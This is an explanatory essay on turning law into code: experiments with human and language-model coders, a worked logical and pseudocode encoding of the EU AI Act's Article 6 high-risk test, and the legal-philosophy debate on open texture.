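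Some of the differences did matter legally. One assistant made "research or study" a single atom, while another split it up. An Australian court had considered research and study separately, so the split version is closer to the law as judges apply it. The same section of the law lists matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether a use is fair. One of the three assistants left out the duty that "shall" creates.

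The researchers found these mistakes in a separate legal review, in which they read each provision in the context of the whole Act, its purpose and the case law. Standard names would not have exposed the mistakes. Even with the review, the researchers could not settle whether an acknowledgment is "sufficient", because the answer depends on the facts of each dispute. The coders marked such atoms with an asterisk to show that a person has to decide.

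More recently, researchers have tried to control more of the encoding process. Bhuiyan, Governatori and Saqi (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology*, set out separate procedures for identifying the atoms, the obligations and permissions, and the logical rules. They compare their results with the 2020 experiment, and knew of no other experiment that had measured how well different coders' legal encodings align. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024), in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, describe a wider move away from treating encoding as literal translation. If coders have to interpret the law, they need to agree on how to interpret it as well as on vocabulary.

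### How the rules fit together

In *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), Escher, Bilik and colleagues checked whether whole programs gave correct advice. They recruited 19 computer scientists (advanced students or recent graduates) and six law students with professional experience. Five of the computer scientists worked alone, eight worked in pairs, and six each worked with a law student. Each of the 15 teams had up to five hours to build an online tool from a short excerpt of the US Bankruptcy Code.

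Bankruptcy cancels many debts, but the excerpt lists three kinds that survive it:

- debts for fraud and similar wrongdoing
- domestic support, such as child support
- repayment of educational benefits, unless this would cause "undue hardship" to the debtor and the debtor's dependents

American courts all treat child support and student loans as separate debts, so someone who owes both needs an answer about each. Legal scholars would call this part of the law determinate and expect it to be easy to automate.

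Only two of the 15 tools applied the provisions correctly. Several teams thought the provisions depended on each other and concluded that a fraudster could escape a debt by taking out a student loan. One pair said this "doesn't seem right" but decided it was what the text meant. Other teams thought that anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy, so their tools stopped there and never mentioned possible relief from student loans.

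One of the correct tools came from the nine teams of computer scientists and the other from the six mixed teams. These numbers are too small to show that lawyers make no difference, but adding a lawyer didn't guarantee a correct program.

The law students generally understood the statute, and most of the problems arose when they explained it to their partners. Five of the six gave their partner a written outline or flowchart, but these plans often left out what should happen when a user had several debts. In one flowchart, a user who reported a fraud debt reached the end without any questions about the other two kinds. The programmers treated the written plan as final, even when their partner asked aloud for something different. In half of the mixed teams, the law student did not help test the tool.

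In the successful mixed team, the law student asked what each program file did, kept returning to the statute during the session, and eventually wrote the instructions as a rough program with explicit "if" and "else if" branches. The two computer scientists who succeeded did so after arguing about whether the provisions were linked. One believed they were, but the other looked up the section and found a consumer law organisation's explanation that showed they were not.

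### What lawyers changed

Lawyers made a bigger difference to how the teams handled "undue hardship". None of the nine computer science teams recognised it as an ambiguous legal term. Six asked users whether it applied to them, one left it out and treated all student debt as permanent, and two copied a definition from disability law, where the phrase concerns employers.

All six law students saw the problem. They knew that most federal courts use the Brunner standard, which requires debtors to show that they could not maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. Courts in two regions use a more lenient test that considers all the circumstances. One law student refused to automate the question and had the tool send users to a lawyer. The other five teams made the standards precise enough for a computer to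 apply, which also made them harsher. Many of the law students replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people who were not living in poverty. Another team asked whether users would be unable to afford food, water or basic necessities, but judges have said that debtors may keep some small comforts, such as a pet.

Legal review therefore replaced one kind of error with another. The computer scientists' tools left the hard question to the user, while most of the mixed teams' tools answered it too strictly. The overly strict tools look more competent and may do more damage, because users can't see that someone has changed the test.

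The computer scientists had few doubts about their work. One remarked early on that "this seems very simple". Fifteen of the 19 were willing to let court clerks without legal training record their tool's output as the official outcome of a case. None of the six law students were, although four would have put their tool on a public advice website.

Escher and colleagues compare the experiment's conditions to those at small nonprofits and weekend hackathons, and warn against applying the results to companies with large budgets and long schedules. The mixed teams spent an average of two hours and 44 minutes on the main task, whereas the lawyer and programmer who encoded French housing benefits in Catala worked side by side for 50 hours. A careful professional team would probably make fewer structural mistakes, but extra time alone would not resolve how generously it should interpret "undue hardship".

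### Language models as coders

A language model can now do the programmer's part of this work, and perhaps some of the lawyer's. Besides the early tests with Catala, researchers have experimented with US benefits rules. *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), from Georgetown University's Beeck Center, covers food assistance and Medicaid in seven states. The researchers used the chatbots ChatGPT and Gemini, and OpenAI's GPT-4o through its programming interface.

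They ran four experiments:

1. They asked the models general questions about eligibility.
2. They asked GPT-4o similar questions and gave it a policy document to work from.
3. They had a model write eligibility rules using a template, with and without policy documents.
4. They had a model generate software code.

The Beeck Center also tried fine-tuning (training a model further on chosen examples) and retrieval-augmented generation (using software to find relevant passages and add them to the prompt).

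These techniques address some of the problems human coders had. A template fixes the terms in advance, much as the agreed list of atoms did in Australia. A policy document gives the model the right text, so it doesn't have to rely on memory, which may mix up states or years. Neither gives the model a rule for cases the text doesn't cover, such as the repeated speed readings.

The Beeck Center wanted to know whether models could produce usable summaries, pseudocode and code, not whether a model writes an equivalent program each time. Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network Showcases Twelve Generative AI Experiments for Benefits Policy* describes prototypes that teams had been developing since June 2024, but the teams chose different benefits and tasks, so their results don't show whether a model's programs are equivalent either. The models available in December 2026 write much better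 code than GPT-4o, which should reduce errors like a missing branch or a rule that won't run.

Repeatability would be fairly easy to measure directly. A developer could give a language model the same article a hundred times, with small changes in the prompt, and run all the resulting programs on the same cases. Escher and colleagues needed 25 people and more than 100 hours of recordings to compare 15 programs. A developer using a language model could produce many more in an afternoon and send a lawyer the provisions for which the programs give different results. Finding those provisions may be the most useful thing language models can add here, even if no single program is trustworthy.

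A developer can make results repeatable by saving one generated program and giving it to every user, so that the same answers always lead to the same category. But the program still contains whatever choices the model happened to make in that run, and users have no way of knowing that the model might have chosen differently in another.

### When coders share a mistake

If two programs give different answers to a question that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. If they give the same answer, how strongly their agreement supports it depends on why the coders agree.

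Suppose two teams encode a yes-or-no rule and each has a 20% chance of getting it wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both will be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. When they agree, they will be wrong in 4 out of 68 cases, or about 6%. But if the rule's wording always misleads either both teams or neither, they will always agree and still be wrong 20% of the time. These numbers are invented to illustrate that a second team can't reveal the first team's mistakes if it always repeats them.

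The bankruptcy experiment suggests that shared mistakes are common. Several teams that had no contact with each other created the same loophole for fraudsters, and Escher and colleagues found no error that was unique to one type of team. The five mixed teams that wrongly made "undue hardship" stricter all did so because they wanted a test that a computer could apply. Judging their tools by how far they agreed would have made the harsher standard look well supported.

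Programs written by language models can also share errors. A hundred programs from one model all depend on the same training, and models from different companies have learned from much of the same public text. If most law firm blogs contain the same misreading of a provision of the AI Act, the models may well repeat it, and so may a human coder who looks the provision up online. Comparing versions is more informative when the coders work from different material, for example when one team uses only the Regulation and another uses the Commission's draft guidelines.

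Even then, someone has to check the programs against cases whose answers come from outside the coding teams. Escher and colleagues could do this for the three kinds of debt because every US court treats them the same way. The Australian researchers could take some test cases from decades of copyright judgments, but they did not call any encoding legally correct, since only a court can decide that.

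## How would the AI Act's high-risk test be written as code?

The logic of Article 6 fits on half a page and needs only "and", "or" and "not" to connect the two routes into the high-risk category, the Article 6(3) exemption and the rule on profiling. The 2026 amendment added three paragraphs about the Annex I route and left the exemption unchanged. Programmers updating an older encoding can find the changes in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an unofficial copy of the Act with additions marked in green and deletions in red.

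### Checking that the Act applies

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The important word is "infers", because all software turns input into output. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) turns the definition into a yes-or-no question for a web tool. Part of the question is whether the system infers its responses or only follows fixed rules.

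That wording suits most products, but it could mislead someone whose software reasons from hand-written rules. The 2026 amendment's list of AI technologies, meant for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, includes expert systems. A program that asked "Does your product use machine learning?" would therefore miss some AI systems.

The code would next check whether the Act applies. The Act covers providers that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, and deployers in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers elsewhere if people use the system's output in the EU. Article 2 excludes systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and systems developed solely for scientific research.

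The exclusion for open-source software is harder to encode. Article 2(12) excludes free and open-source AI systems from the Act unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50. A program that checks all the exclusions first and stops when one applies would exempt an open-source tool for ranking job applicants before reaching the test that classifies it as high-risk. The programmer can avoid this by leaving the open-source exclusion out of the scope check. This doesn't affect the result of the high-risk test, because the exclusion never applies to high-risk systems.

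### The Annex I route

The Annex I route applies when an AI system is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product.

The amended Article 3(14) describes two kinds of safety component. One has the intended purpose of preventing or reducing risks to the health and safety of people or property. The other endangers them if it fails, whatever its purpose. In the European Commission's draft guidelines, an AI system that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently is meant to save energy, but it counts as a safety component if a fault could cause carbon monoxide or an explosion. A system that only adjusts the heating schedule does not count if the worst result is a cold room or a higher bill. In code:

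```
safety_component = safety_function or failure_endangers
```

The amendment then added two paragraphs to Article 6, which appear in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*. Under paragraph 1a, a system is not a safety component if it is used solely for non-safety aspects of purposes such as convenience, performance optimisation or quality control. Under paragraph 1b, such a system is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

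Even without two more lines of code for these paragraphs, the original line still gives the right result in nearly every case. A system used only for convenience has no safety function, and paragraph 1b puts the dangerous ones back in the high-risk category.

The possible exception concerns property. Article 3(14) refers to the health and safety "of persons or property", while paragraph 1b mentions only "health and safety". Suppose an AI feature optimises a boiler's energy use, and a fault could ruin the boiler without hurting anyone. The feature is a safety component under Article 3(14), but paragraph 1a excludes it. Whether paragraph 1b restores that status depends on whether "health and safety" includes property there too. A programmer has to settle this question before the code will run, even though a lawyer advising on the Act might never encounter it.

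A programmer could make a simpler mistake with the condition about outside assessment. Some safety laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows the official technical standards. According to the draft guidelines and a recital in the EU's new toy safety law, using this option does not change the system's classification. The question "Will an outside body assess your product?" would therefore give the wrong result for a toy maker who relies on the standards. The program has to check what the law requires for that kind of product, regardless of which procedure the manufacturer chooses.

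The new paragraph 1c narrows the condition. An outside assessment no longer counts if the only reason for it is something other than health and safety, such as interference with radio signals. The whole route then looks like this:

```
annex_i_route = (regulated_product or
                 (part_of_regulated_product and safety_component))
                and outside_assessment_for_health_or_safety
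```

### The Annex III route and the exemption

Annex III has 25 entries in eight areas, counting critical infrastructure as one entry. Annex III applies to a system if its intended purpose includes one of the listed uses.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the code does not need to check at this stage whether a human makes the final decision, because human involvement does not change what a system is for. It can matter later, as evidence that the system only does minor work and so qualifies for an exemption, but a provider can't obtain the exemption just by telling customers to keep a human involved.

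Article 6(3) lists four conditions for the exemption. The system must be intended to do one of the following:

- (a) perform a narrow procedural task
- (b) improve the result of a human activity that is already complete
- (c) detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a human properly reviews it
- (d) perform a preparatory task for an assessment that falls under Annex III

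None of these exceptions applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. An AI system's processing is always automated, so the program only has to check whether the system processes personal data and whether it uses that data to evaluate someone.

The person profiled can be anyone, not only a job applicant. The draft guidelines describe a system that looks for unusual decisions in a company's recruitment process and also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. The system might satisfy condition (c), but it remains high-risk because it profiles the recruiters. A program that checked only whether a system profiles applicants would exempt it by mistake.

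### The complete test

In logical notation, `↔` means "if and only if", `∧` means "and", `∨` means "or" and `¬` means "not". For an AI system *s*:

```
HighRisk(s) ↔ AI(s) ∧ InScope(s) ∧ [AnnexI(s) ∨ (AnnexIII(s) ∧ ¬Exempt(s))]

Exempt(s)   ↔ [A(s) ∨ B(s) ∨ C(s) ∨ D(s)] ∧ ¬Profiles(s)
```

The exemption applies only to the Annex III route, so `¬Exempt(s)` belongs inside the square brackets. If a programmer moved it outside, the code could exempt a safety component because it also performs a narrow procedural task.

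Substituting the second line into the first gives a more convenient rule for Annex III. A system with an Annex III use is high-risk if it profiles people or if it meets none of the four conditions. The pseudocode uses this version, and assumes that a separate check for banned practices has already taken place:

```
classify(s):
    if not is_ai_system(s) or not in_scope(s):
        return "the Act does not apply"

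    grounds = []
    notes = []

    if annex_i_route(s):
        add "Annex I" to grounds

    if has_annex_iii_use(s):
        if profiles_people(s) or not meets_a_condition(s):
            add "Annex III" to grounds
        else:
            add "exempt: document and register" to notes

    return grounds, notes
```

If the list of grounds is empty, the system is not high-risk. The program still needs the note, because a provider that uses the exemption must document its assessment before it sells the system, and must register the system in the EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept both duties.

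According to the draft guidelines, the documented assessment should include the system's intended purpose, why its use falls under Annex III, which exemption condition applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. These items correspond closely to the program's inputs, so the program could produce an outline of the document, but a person would still have to supply the reasons.

Schnitzer and colleagues check the four conditions before checking for profiling, but reversing the order gives the same classification with less work. If a system with an Annex III use profiles people, the provider doesn't have to decide whether its task is "narrow" or "preparatory".

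### Is one condition enough?

The formula treats a system as exempt if it meets one of the four conditions and does not profile anyone, but the wording of Article 6(3) leaves unclear whether this is enough. Its first part exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Its second part applies that rule where the system meets any of the four conditions.

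On one reading, the conditions define when the risk is low enough, so meeting one of them settles the matter. On the other, the provider must meet a condition and also show that there is no significant risk. The readings lead to different code:

```
# Reading 1: one condition is enough
exempt = (a or b or c or d) and not profiles_people

# Reading 2: the absence of significant risk is a separate test
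exempt = (a or b or c or d) and not significant_risk
         and not profiles_people
```

The two versions give different results only for a system that meets a condition but is still risky. For example, a tool might convert CVs into a standard layout but often drop foreign qualifications. Its intended task is narrow and procedural, so the first version exempts it. Under the second, the provider would have to find out how often the tool drops qualifications and how much that harms applicants. This extra input would require companies to weigh risks, which the Act mostly doesn't ask them to do.

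The second reading gives weight to the opening words of Article 6(3), and it fits the general principle that exceptions to protective rules should be narrow. The first reading better explains the second part of the article, which seems to say when the opening rule applies. It also fits the Commission's power to add or modify conditions, which suggests that the list is meant to mark the boundary. The European Parliament and Council did not settle the question in their 2026 amendment. A recital mentions "certain conditions" and the absence of significant risk in the same sentence, without explaining how they relate.

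The draft guidelines adopt the first reading, in which meeting one condition is enough, even if some risk remains, and there is no separate risk assessment. They also describe the list of four conditions as exhaustive. This rules out a third reading, in which the conditions are only examples and a provider could argue that its system is harmless for some other reason.

But the draft then restores part of the second reading. Providers must interpret the conditions narrowly and in light of the requirement that the system does not materially influence the decision. The tool that loses qualifications is therefore less certain to be exempt, because a recruiter who never sees an applicant's degree may well decide differently.

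The programmer should build this requirement into each condition separately. A single general requirement, `and not influences_decision`, would interfere with condition (c). Under that condition, the draft lets a system flag an earlier decision as unusual, after which a human may review the decision and change it. The system has then influenced the outcome in a way the condition permits.

The draft adds another restriction for combined systems. If several AI systems work together and their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals, the provider must classify the combination as a single system. A component that would be exempt by itself then loses the exemption. This includes AI agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose. The draft's version of the exemption is roughly:

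```
exempt = (a or b or c or d)      # each one read narrowly
         and not part_of_influential_combination
         and not profiles_people
```

Since the guidelines are not final and do not bind the courts, a careful developer could also keep the second reading in the program. The program would apply both readings and refer a system to a lawyer whenever the results differ.

### Two CV tools

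One product for recruiters might read job applications and rank the candidates. Another might use a language model to find the dates, employers and qualifications in each CV and copy them into a standard template, without judging or leaving out anything.

The table shows what the program needs to know about them, following the draft guidelines. A lookup is something a person can find in a legal text, an official list or company records. A technical fact is something an engineer can establish by examining the product. A legal judgement requires someone to decide whether the facts fit the law's words. A dash means the program does not need the answer.

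| Input | Kind | Ranking tool | Reformatting tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | Legal judgement | Yes | Yes |
| Does it have the required link to the EU? | Lookup | Yes | Yes |
| Does an exclusion apply? | Legal judgement | No | No |
| Is it a product covered by an Annex I law? | Lookup | No | No |
| Is it part of such a product? | Technical fact | No | No |
| Does it have a safety function? | Legal judgement | – | – |
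| Would its failure endanger people or property? | Technical fact | – | – |
| Does the law require outside assessment for health or safety? | Lookup | – | – |
| Does it have an Annex III use? | Legal judgement | Yes | Yes |
| Does it process personal data? | Technical fact | Yes | Yes |
| Does it evaluate a person? | Legal judgement | Yes | No |
| (a) Is its task narrow and procedural? | Legal judgement | – | Yes |
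| (b) Does it improve finished human work? | Legal judgement | – | – |
| (c) Does it only detect patterns in decisions? | Legal judgement | – | – |
| (d) Is its task preparatory? | Legal judgement | – | – |
| Is it part of a combination that influences decisions? | Legal judgement | – | No |
| **Result** | | **High-risk** | **Exempt** |

The ranking tool is high-risk because recruitment is an Annex III use and the tool profiles people by evaluating them from their personal data. It would be high-risk even without the profiling rule. Under the draft guidelines, a system that scores or ranks its input does more than a narrow procedural task, and one that evaluates an individual case does more than prepare for a decision.

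The reformatting tool resembles the draft's examples of procedural work, such as a system for visa applications that scans documents, files them in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates. That system can be exempt as long as it doesn't hide documents, label them as more or less useful, or suggest what to do next.

Small changes to the reformatting tool or how it is sold would change the result. If the developer adds a "strong match" label, the tool evaluates applicants and becomes high-risk. If the company sells it as the first stage of the ranking tool, the two together influence hiring, and the reformatting part can no longer be exempted separately. If the company sells it as a general document converter and consistently excludes recruitment, it has no Annex III use, so it needs neither the exemption nor the registration.

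Of the 16 inputs, three are lookups, three are technical facts and ten are legal judgements. Some labels are debatable, and the table probably makes the task look slightly easier than it is. For instance, an engineer can find out what happens when a component fails, but someone still has to decide how likely the harm must be before the failure "endangers" anyone. The table also counts "Does it have an Annex III use?" as one input, although it covers 25 entries.

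Only one of the five inputs for the Annex I route is a legal judgement, compared with seven of the eight for Annex III and its exemption. Manufacturers of lifts or medical devices usually know which safety laws apply to them, because they had to comply with those laws before the AI Act existed. A company that sells recruitment software has much less existing information to rely on. Programs should therefore be more reliable for the Annex I route, but many of the systems that worry people most, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing, fall under Annex III.

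The program needs four legal judgements to classify the ranking tool and six to exempt the reformatting tool. Exemption takes more because, under Article 6(3), profiling alone can defeat it, while a provider that wants it must rule out everything that could defeat it. If each judgement had a 95% chance of being right, a figure invented for illustration, and mistakes were independent, all four would be right about 81% of the time and all six about 74%. Some mistakes would not affect the result, but a program with perfect logic could still be wrong fairly often.

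### How researchers have formalised the Act

Published formalisations differ even on the number of risk categories. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak, 2025) refers to three risk levels. Schnitzer and colleagues use four, add an "out of scope" result, and let a system be both high-risk and limited-risk.

Gil Gasiola's *Rebuilding the pyramid* represents the classification as a binary decision diagram, a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a final result. This format helps find gaps, because every possible set of answers must lead to a result. It also allows only one result per set, which seems to conflict with the Act's overlapping duties. Gil Gasiola therefore treats the transparency duties as a parallel set of rules instead of a risk level.

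The diagram also has a separate "non-high risk" level for systems that have an Annex III use but pose no significant risk. The reformatting tool belongs there. Putting it in the same category as a spam filter would hide its provider's duty to document and register it. Schnitzer and colleagues' four categories have no equivalent level. Gil Gasiola wrote before the 2026 amendment, but the separate level is still justified because the amendment kept the registration duty.

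Gil Gasiola also distinguishes two kinds of exception to the bans in Article 5. Some exist because legislators balanced the danger against another interest, and others because the practice isn't excessively risky. A program would treat both as "unless", so the code wouldn't show the difference. Knowing the difference could still help a lawyer interpret an exception.

*To Be High-Risk, or Not To Be* (2023), by Delaram Golpayegani, Harshvardhan Pandit and Dave Lewis, uses five concepts instead of a series of questions to describe each Annex III use in the draft Act. The concepts are the domain, the system's purpose, its capability, who deploys it, and who is subject to it. For the ranking tool, these would be employment, selecting candidates, ranking, an employer and job applicants. A company could store the description with its other product records, and a program could compare it with every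 Annex III entry at once.

The five concepts work well for deciding whether a system has an Annex III use, but they do not directly provide the information needed to apply the exemption. Conditions (b) and (c) depend on whether a human has already finished the work, and condition (d) depends on whether the assessment has started. An encoding of the final Act would need at least one more concept, for the system's place in the decision process.

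Lawniczak's study examines the logic needed for the whole Act. Ordinary logic deals with what is true, but much of the Act concerns what people must do, what they believe and when they must act. For example, a provider must take corrective action if it has reason to consider that its system breaks the rules, even if the system turns out to comply. The study uses LogiKEy, a framework that lets researchers define different logics inside one proof assistant, a program that checks formal reasoning.

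Duties that arise when someone has broken another duty are especially awkward. Lawniczak discusses four statements of the following kind:

1. A high-risk system ought to comply with the requirements.
2. If it does not comply, the provider ought to correct it.
3. If it complies, the provider ought not to correct it.
4. The system does not comply.

A person sees no conflict between these statements, but they can conflict in standard deontic logic, the most studied logic of obligations. The second and fourth statements imply that the provider ought to correct the system. But the first statement, that the system ought to comply, and a common formalisation of the third together imply that the provider ought not to correct it. The logic does not allow both conclusions. Lawniczak acknowledges that "need not" may be a better translation than "must not" in the third statement, and that change alone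 could remove the conflict.

Lawniczak had more success with a logic that distinguishes ideal duties from those that arise after something has gone wrong. It could represent the Article 5 bans and selected duties of the second kind. An automated prover checked example conclusions, and another program, a model finder, looked for counterexamples. Representing who has which duty was harder. In one logic for this purpose, the model finder found no situation in which all the rules held together, probably because such situations would have to be infinitely large.

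The high-risk test does not need most of this machinery. Under Article 6, certain systems "shall be considered" high-risk, which defines a category without ordering anyone to do anything. Deontic logic becomes useful afterwards, when a program has to work out the provider's duties. Of the features Lawniczak lists, exceptions and vague terms matter most for Article 6, but the reported experiments covered neither. Catala can already handle the exceptions. For vague terms, Lawniczak suggests fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A program could then rate a task as 0.7 "preparatory", but Article 6 requires a yes or a no, so someone would have to choose the cut-off.

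### Two short formulas with mistakes in them

Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, created a set of test cases for software that applies the Act. In the background to their work, they sum up its core logic in two formulas. Here `∃` means "there is", `∀` means "for every" and `→` means "if … then":

```
(1)  Banned(s) ↔ ∃p (Performs(s,p) ∧ ProhibitedPractice(p))

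(2)  MarketEligible(s) ↔ ∃c (InCategory(s,c) ∧ HighRiskCategory(c))
                         ∧ ∀o (Obligation(o) → Satisfies(s,o))
```

The first formula bans a system if it performs a prohibited practice. The second is meant to require a high-risk system to meet its obligations before it can go on the market. Read literally, it allows a system on the market only if it is high-risk and meets every obligation, so it keeps out every system that is not high-risk. For example, a spam filter is in no high-risk category, so the part before the second `∧` is false and the formula keeps the filter off the market.

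Davvetas and colleagues clearly don't believe this, since they write elsewhere that the Act largely exempts spam filters. The mistake comes from using "and" where the law has "if … then". High-risk status is the reason a system has these obligations, but the formula turns it into a requirement for being sold. A better version is:

```
MarketEligible(s) ↔ ¬Banned(s)
                    ∧ [HighRisk(s) → ∀o (HighRiskDuty(o) → Satisfies(s,o))]
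```

An "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so the spam filter passes. The corrected formula also fixes two other problems. The original formula lets a banned system be "market eligible" if it belongs to a high-risk category and satisfies the obligations, and its `Obligation(o)` covers every obligation, not just the duties for high-risk systems. The correction is still incomplete because it omits the transparency duties and does not separate the provider's duties from the deployer's.

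The first formula has a less obvious weakness, which the 2026 amendment made worse. `Banned(s)` depends only on the system, but some bans also depend on what people do. Under the new rules on intimate images, a provider may sell an image generator that someone could misuse to make intimate images of a person without consent, if this is not its intended purpose and the provider has put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. A deployer who uses the generator to make such images still breaks the law. The formula therefore needs to include who is acting and what they do, as well as the system.

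The error in the second formula probably had little effect, because Davvetas and colleagues based their test cases on flowcharts drawn from the Act and included 99 minimal-risk systems among the 339 cases. A programmer could easily have caught the error by trying the formula on a spam filter, or by using a model finder to search for a lawful system that is not high-risk, since the formula permits none.

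Another mistake is harder to detect automatically. Davvetas and colleagues base their limited-risk category on Articles 50 and 10, but Article 10 sets data requirements only for high-risk systems. A proof assistant would not catch this unless someone had also encoded what Article 10 covers.

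## Can software handle legal terms with no fixed boundary?

Ten of the 16 inputs to the high-risk test are legal judgements. Several depend on phrases like "narrow procedural task", which have clear cases but no boundary that anyone could fix in advance. Philosophers call this property open texture, and their debate about it predates legal software.

### Cats, gold and vehicles in the park

The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in a 1945 article, "Verifiability". He imagined a creature that looks like a cat but grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Nobody has decided whether such a creature would be a cat, because nobody has needed to. A more careful definition would settle only the odd cases its author had thought of. Waismann believed that most words for physical things are like this, even precise ones. For example, a metal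 might pass every chemical test for gold but also give off a kind of radiation no one had seen before.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. His example, from a 1958 article and *The Concept of Law* (1961), is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't decided what they would want in each case. Someone who bans vehicles to keep a park quiet has not yet weighed that quiet against the pleasure of children in toy cars. A court that rules on the toy car has to make this choice, which makes the rule more precise. A programmer who writes `toy_car => vehicle` before any court has ruled makes the same choice without a court's authority.

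EU legislators have already amended the Act to address a use of AI they hadn't planned for. The European Parliament and Council added the bans on AI-generated intimate images in 2026 partly because tools for making them had become widely used since the Act was adopted.

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, replied to Hart in 1958 that even the cases that look clear depend on a rule's purpose. Suppose a park bans vehicles, and local patriots want to mount a working military truck there on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but the ban probably wasn't meant for it. Fuller also imagined a rule against sleeping in railway stations. One man dozes upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. Another has settled on a bench with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. A program that checks only whether someone is asleep would fine the waiting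 passenger but not the man with the blanket.

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer later defended Hart on this point. He argued that the truck is a vehicle, so the rule plainly applies to it, even if the result may be bad. Officials can have good reasons to follow the plain words anyway, because people need to predict what the law requires. Noel Struchiner, Ivar Hannikainen and Guilherme Almeida tested ordinary people's intuitions in *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2020) and found that a rule's text and purpose both affected whether participants thought someone had broken it, with text counting for more.

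Philosophers dispute whether a legal term can be applied from its wording alone, but the question is more settled for the AI Act. The Court of Justice routinely interprets EU law by its wording, context and objectives, so a program that encodes only the wording omits part of the method the Court would use to judge the program's answers.

### Other reasons a term can be unclear

An ambiguous provision has a small number of distinct meanings. Routen and Bench-Capon (1991), in *Hierarchical formalizations*, note that legislation usually allows several readings and that anyone who formalises it must choose one. They trace this use of logic to Layman Allen, who worked on words such as "unless" and on the difference between "if" and "if and only if". The missing word "property" in Article 6(1b) is a problem of this kind. Software can handle ambiguity fairly well, because a program can run both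 readings, as it could for Article 6(3). But the coder must first notice the ambiguity, which may be visible in only some of the AI Act's 24 equally authentic language versions.

Some terms are vague because they describe a point on a scale. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Act Update*, a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, that work-related decisions fall under Annex III only if they "reach a threshold of significance". Giving shifts to the workers with the best punctuality records is significant enough, while allocating office space and lunch times is not. Allocating holiday dates is somewhere in between. A legislator willing to accept a few arbitrary results could settle such cases with a sharper threshold. Waismann thought more accurate rules could remedy vagueness but never open texture, which he described as the possibility of vagueness.

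Legislators also leave some terms open on purpose so that a later decision-maker with more information can fill them in. Under the 2026 amendment, a provider whose image generator could foreseeably produce intimate images needs "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably make such images less likely. The state of the art changes from month to month, so a fixed list of safeguards in the software would go out of date. The program should instead ask for the evidence and refer the question to a person.

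### Asking, defining and making exceptions

The easiest way to handle an open term is to ask the user about it. In their work on Supplementary Benefit, Bench-Capon and colleagues planned to define the lowest-level legal concepts "in terms that the user can be expected to know about". An AI Act program could ask an engineer whether a machine can still brake after its AI component fails, instead of asking whether the failure "endangers" anyone. Engineers can answer the braking question much more reliably. But whoever wrote that question has already interpreted the legal term, and the user cannot see how.

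A programmer can also replace the term with a sharp definition. For example, a program could treat two documents as "exact duplicates" only if the files are identical. It would then miss a second scan of the same passport page, because the new scan makes a slightly different file. This error does little harm, but the bankruptcy teams that turned "minimal standard of living" into the poverty line made the law harsher for real debtors. Sharp definitions are safer when they cover only the clear cases. The programmer can encode that identical files are duplicates and that a bank statement and a passport are not, and leave everything in between undecided.

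Rules with exceptions, which Catala already handles, allow for later corrections. Routen and Bench-Capon argued for a similar structure using the British Housing Act 1985, whose general rule on "secure" tenancies has exceptions elsewhere in the Act, including one for long tenancies.

The same structure suits an open term. The programmer starts with a default, such as "a tool that only reformats documents performs a narrow procedural task", and adds an exception whenever someone finds a counterexample. Until then, the program applies the default without flagging any uncertainty. For example, a program would classify Fuller's memorial truck as an ordinary vehicle until someone added an exception for memorials.

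### Arguing from earlier cases

Lawyers often decide whether a term applies by comparing a new case with old ones. Trevor Bench-Capon and Marek Sergot proposed a way to do this with rules in a 1988 paper, "Towards a Rule-Based Representation of Open Texture in Law". They were willing to let the rules conflict. The program would hold considerations for and against applying a term, build the arguments on both sides, and leave the choice to the user. For the AI Act, such rules might look like this:

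```
narrow_task(s)      if  s only puts documents into a standard format
not narrow_task(s)  if  s scores or ranks documents
not narrow_task(s)  if  s hides documents from the reader
```

If a tool reformats visa files and also hides pages it can't read, a programmer might record both the first and the third consideration. A conventional program would need a rule for which one takes precedence. Bench-Capon and Sergot's program would show the user both, which reflects the conflict more accurately but doesn't classify the tool.

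HYPO, a program Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland developed in the 1980s, works directly with precedents. It covered American trade secret law and described each case along "dimensions" that favour one side more or less strongly, such as how many outsiders the owner had told about the secret. In a new dispute, HYPO cited the most similar past cases for one side, responded for the other side by pointing out differences or citing counterexamples, and then gave a rebuttal. Later researchers built on this work to predict outcomes, and one of their programs was right in about nine in ten trade secret cases.

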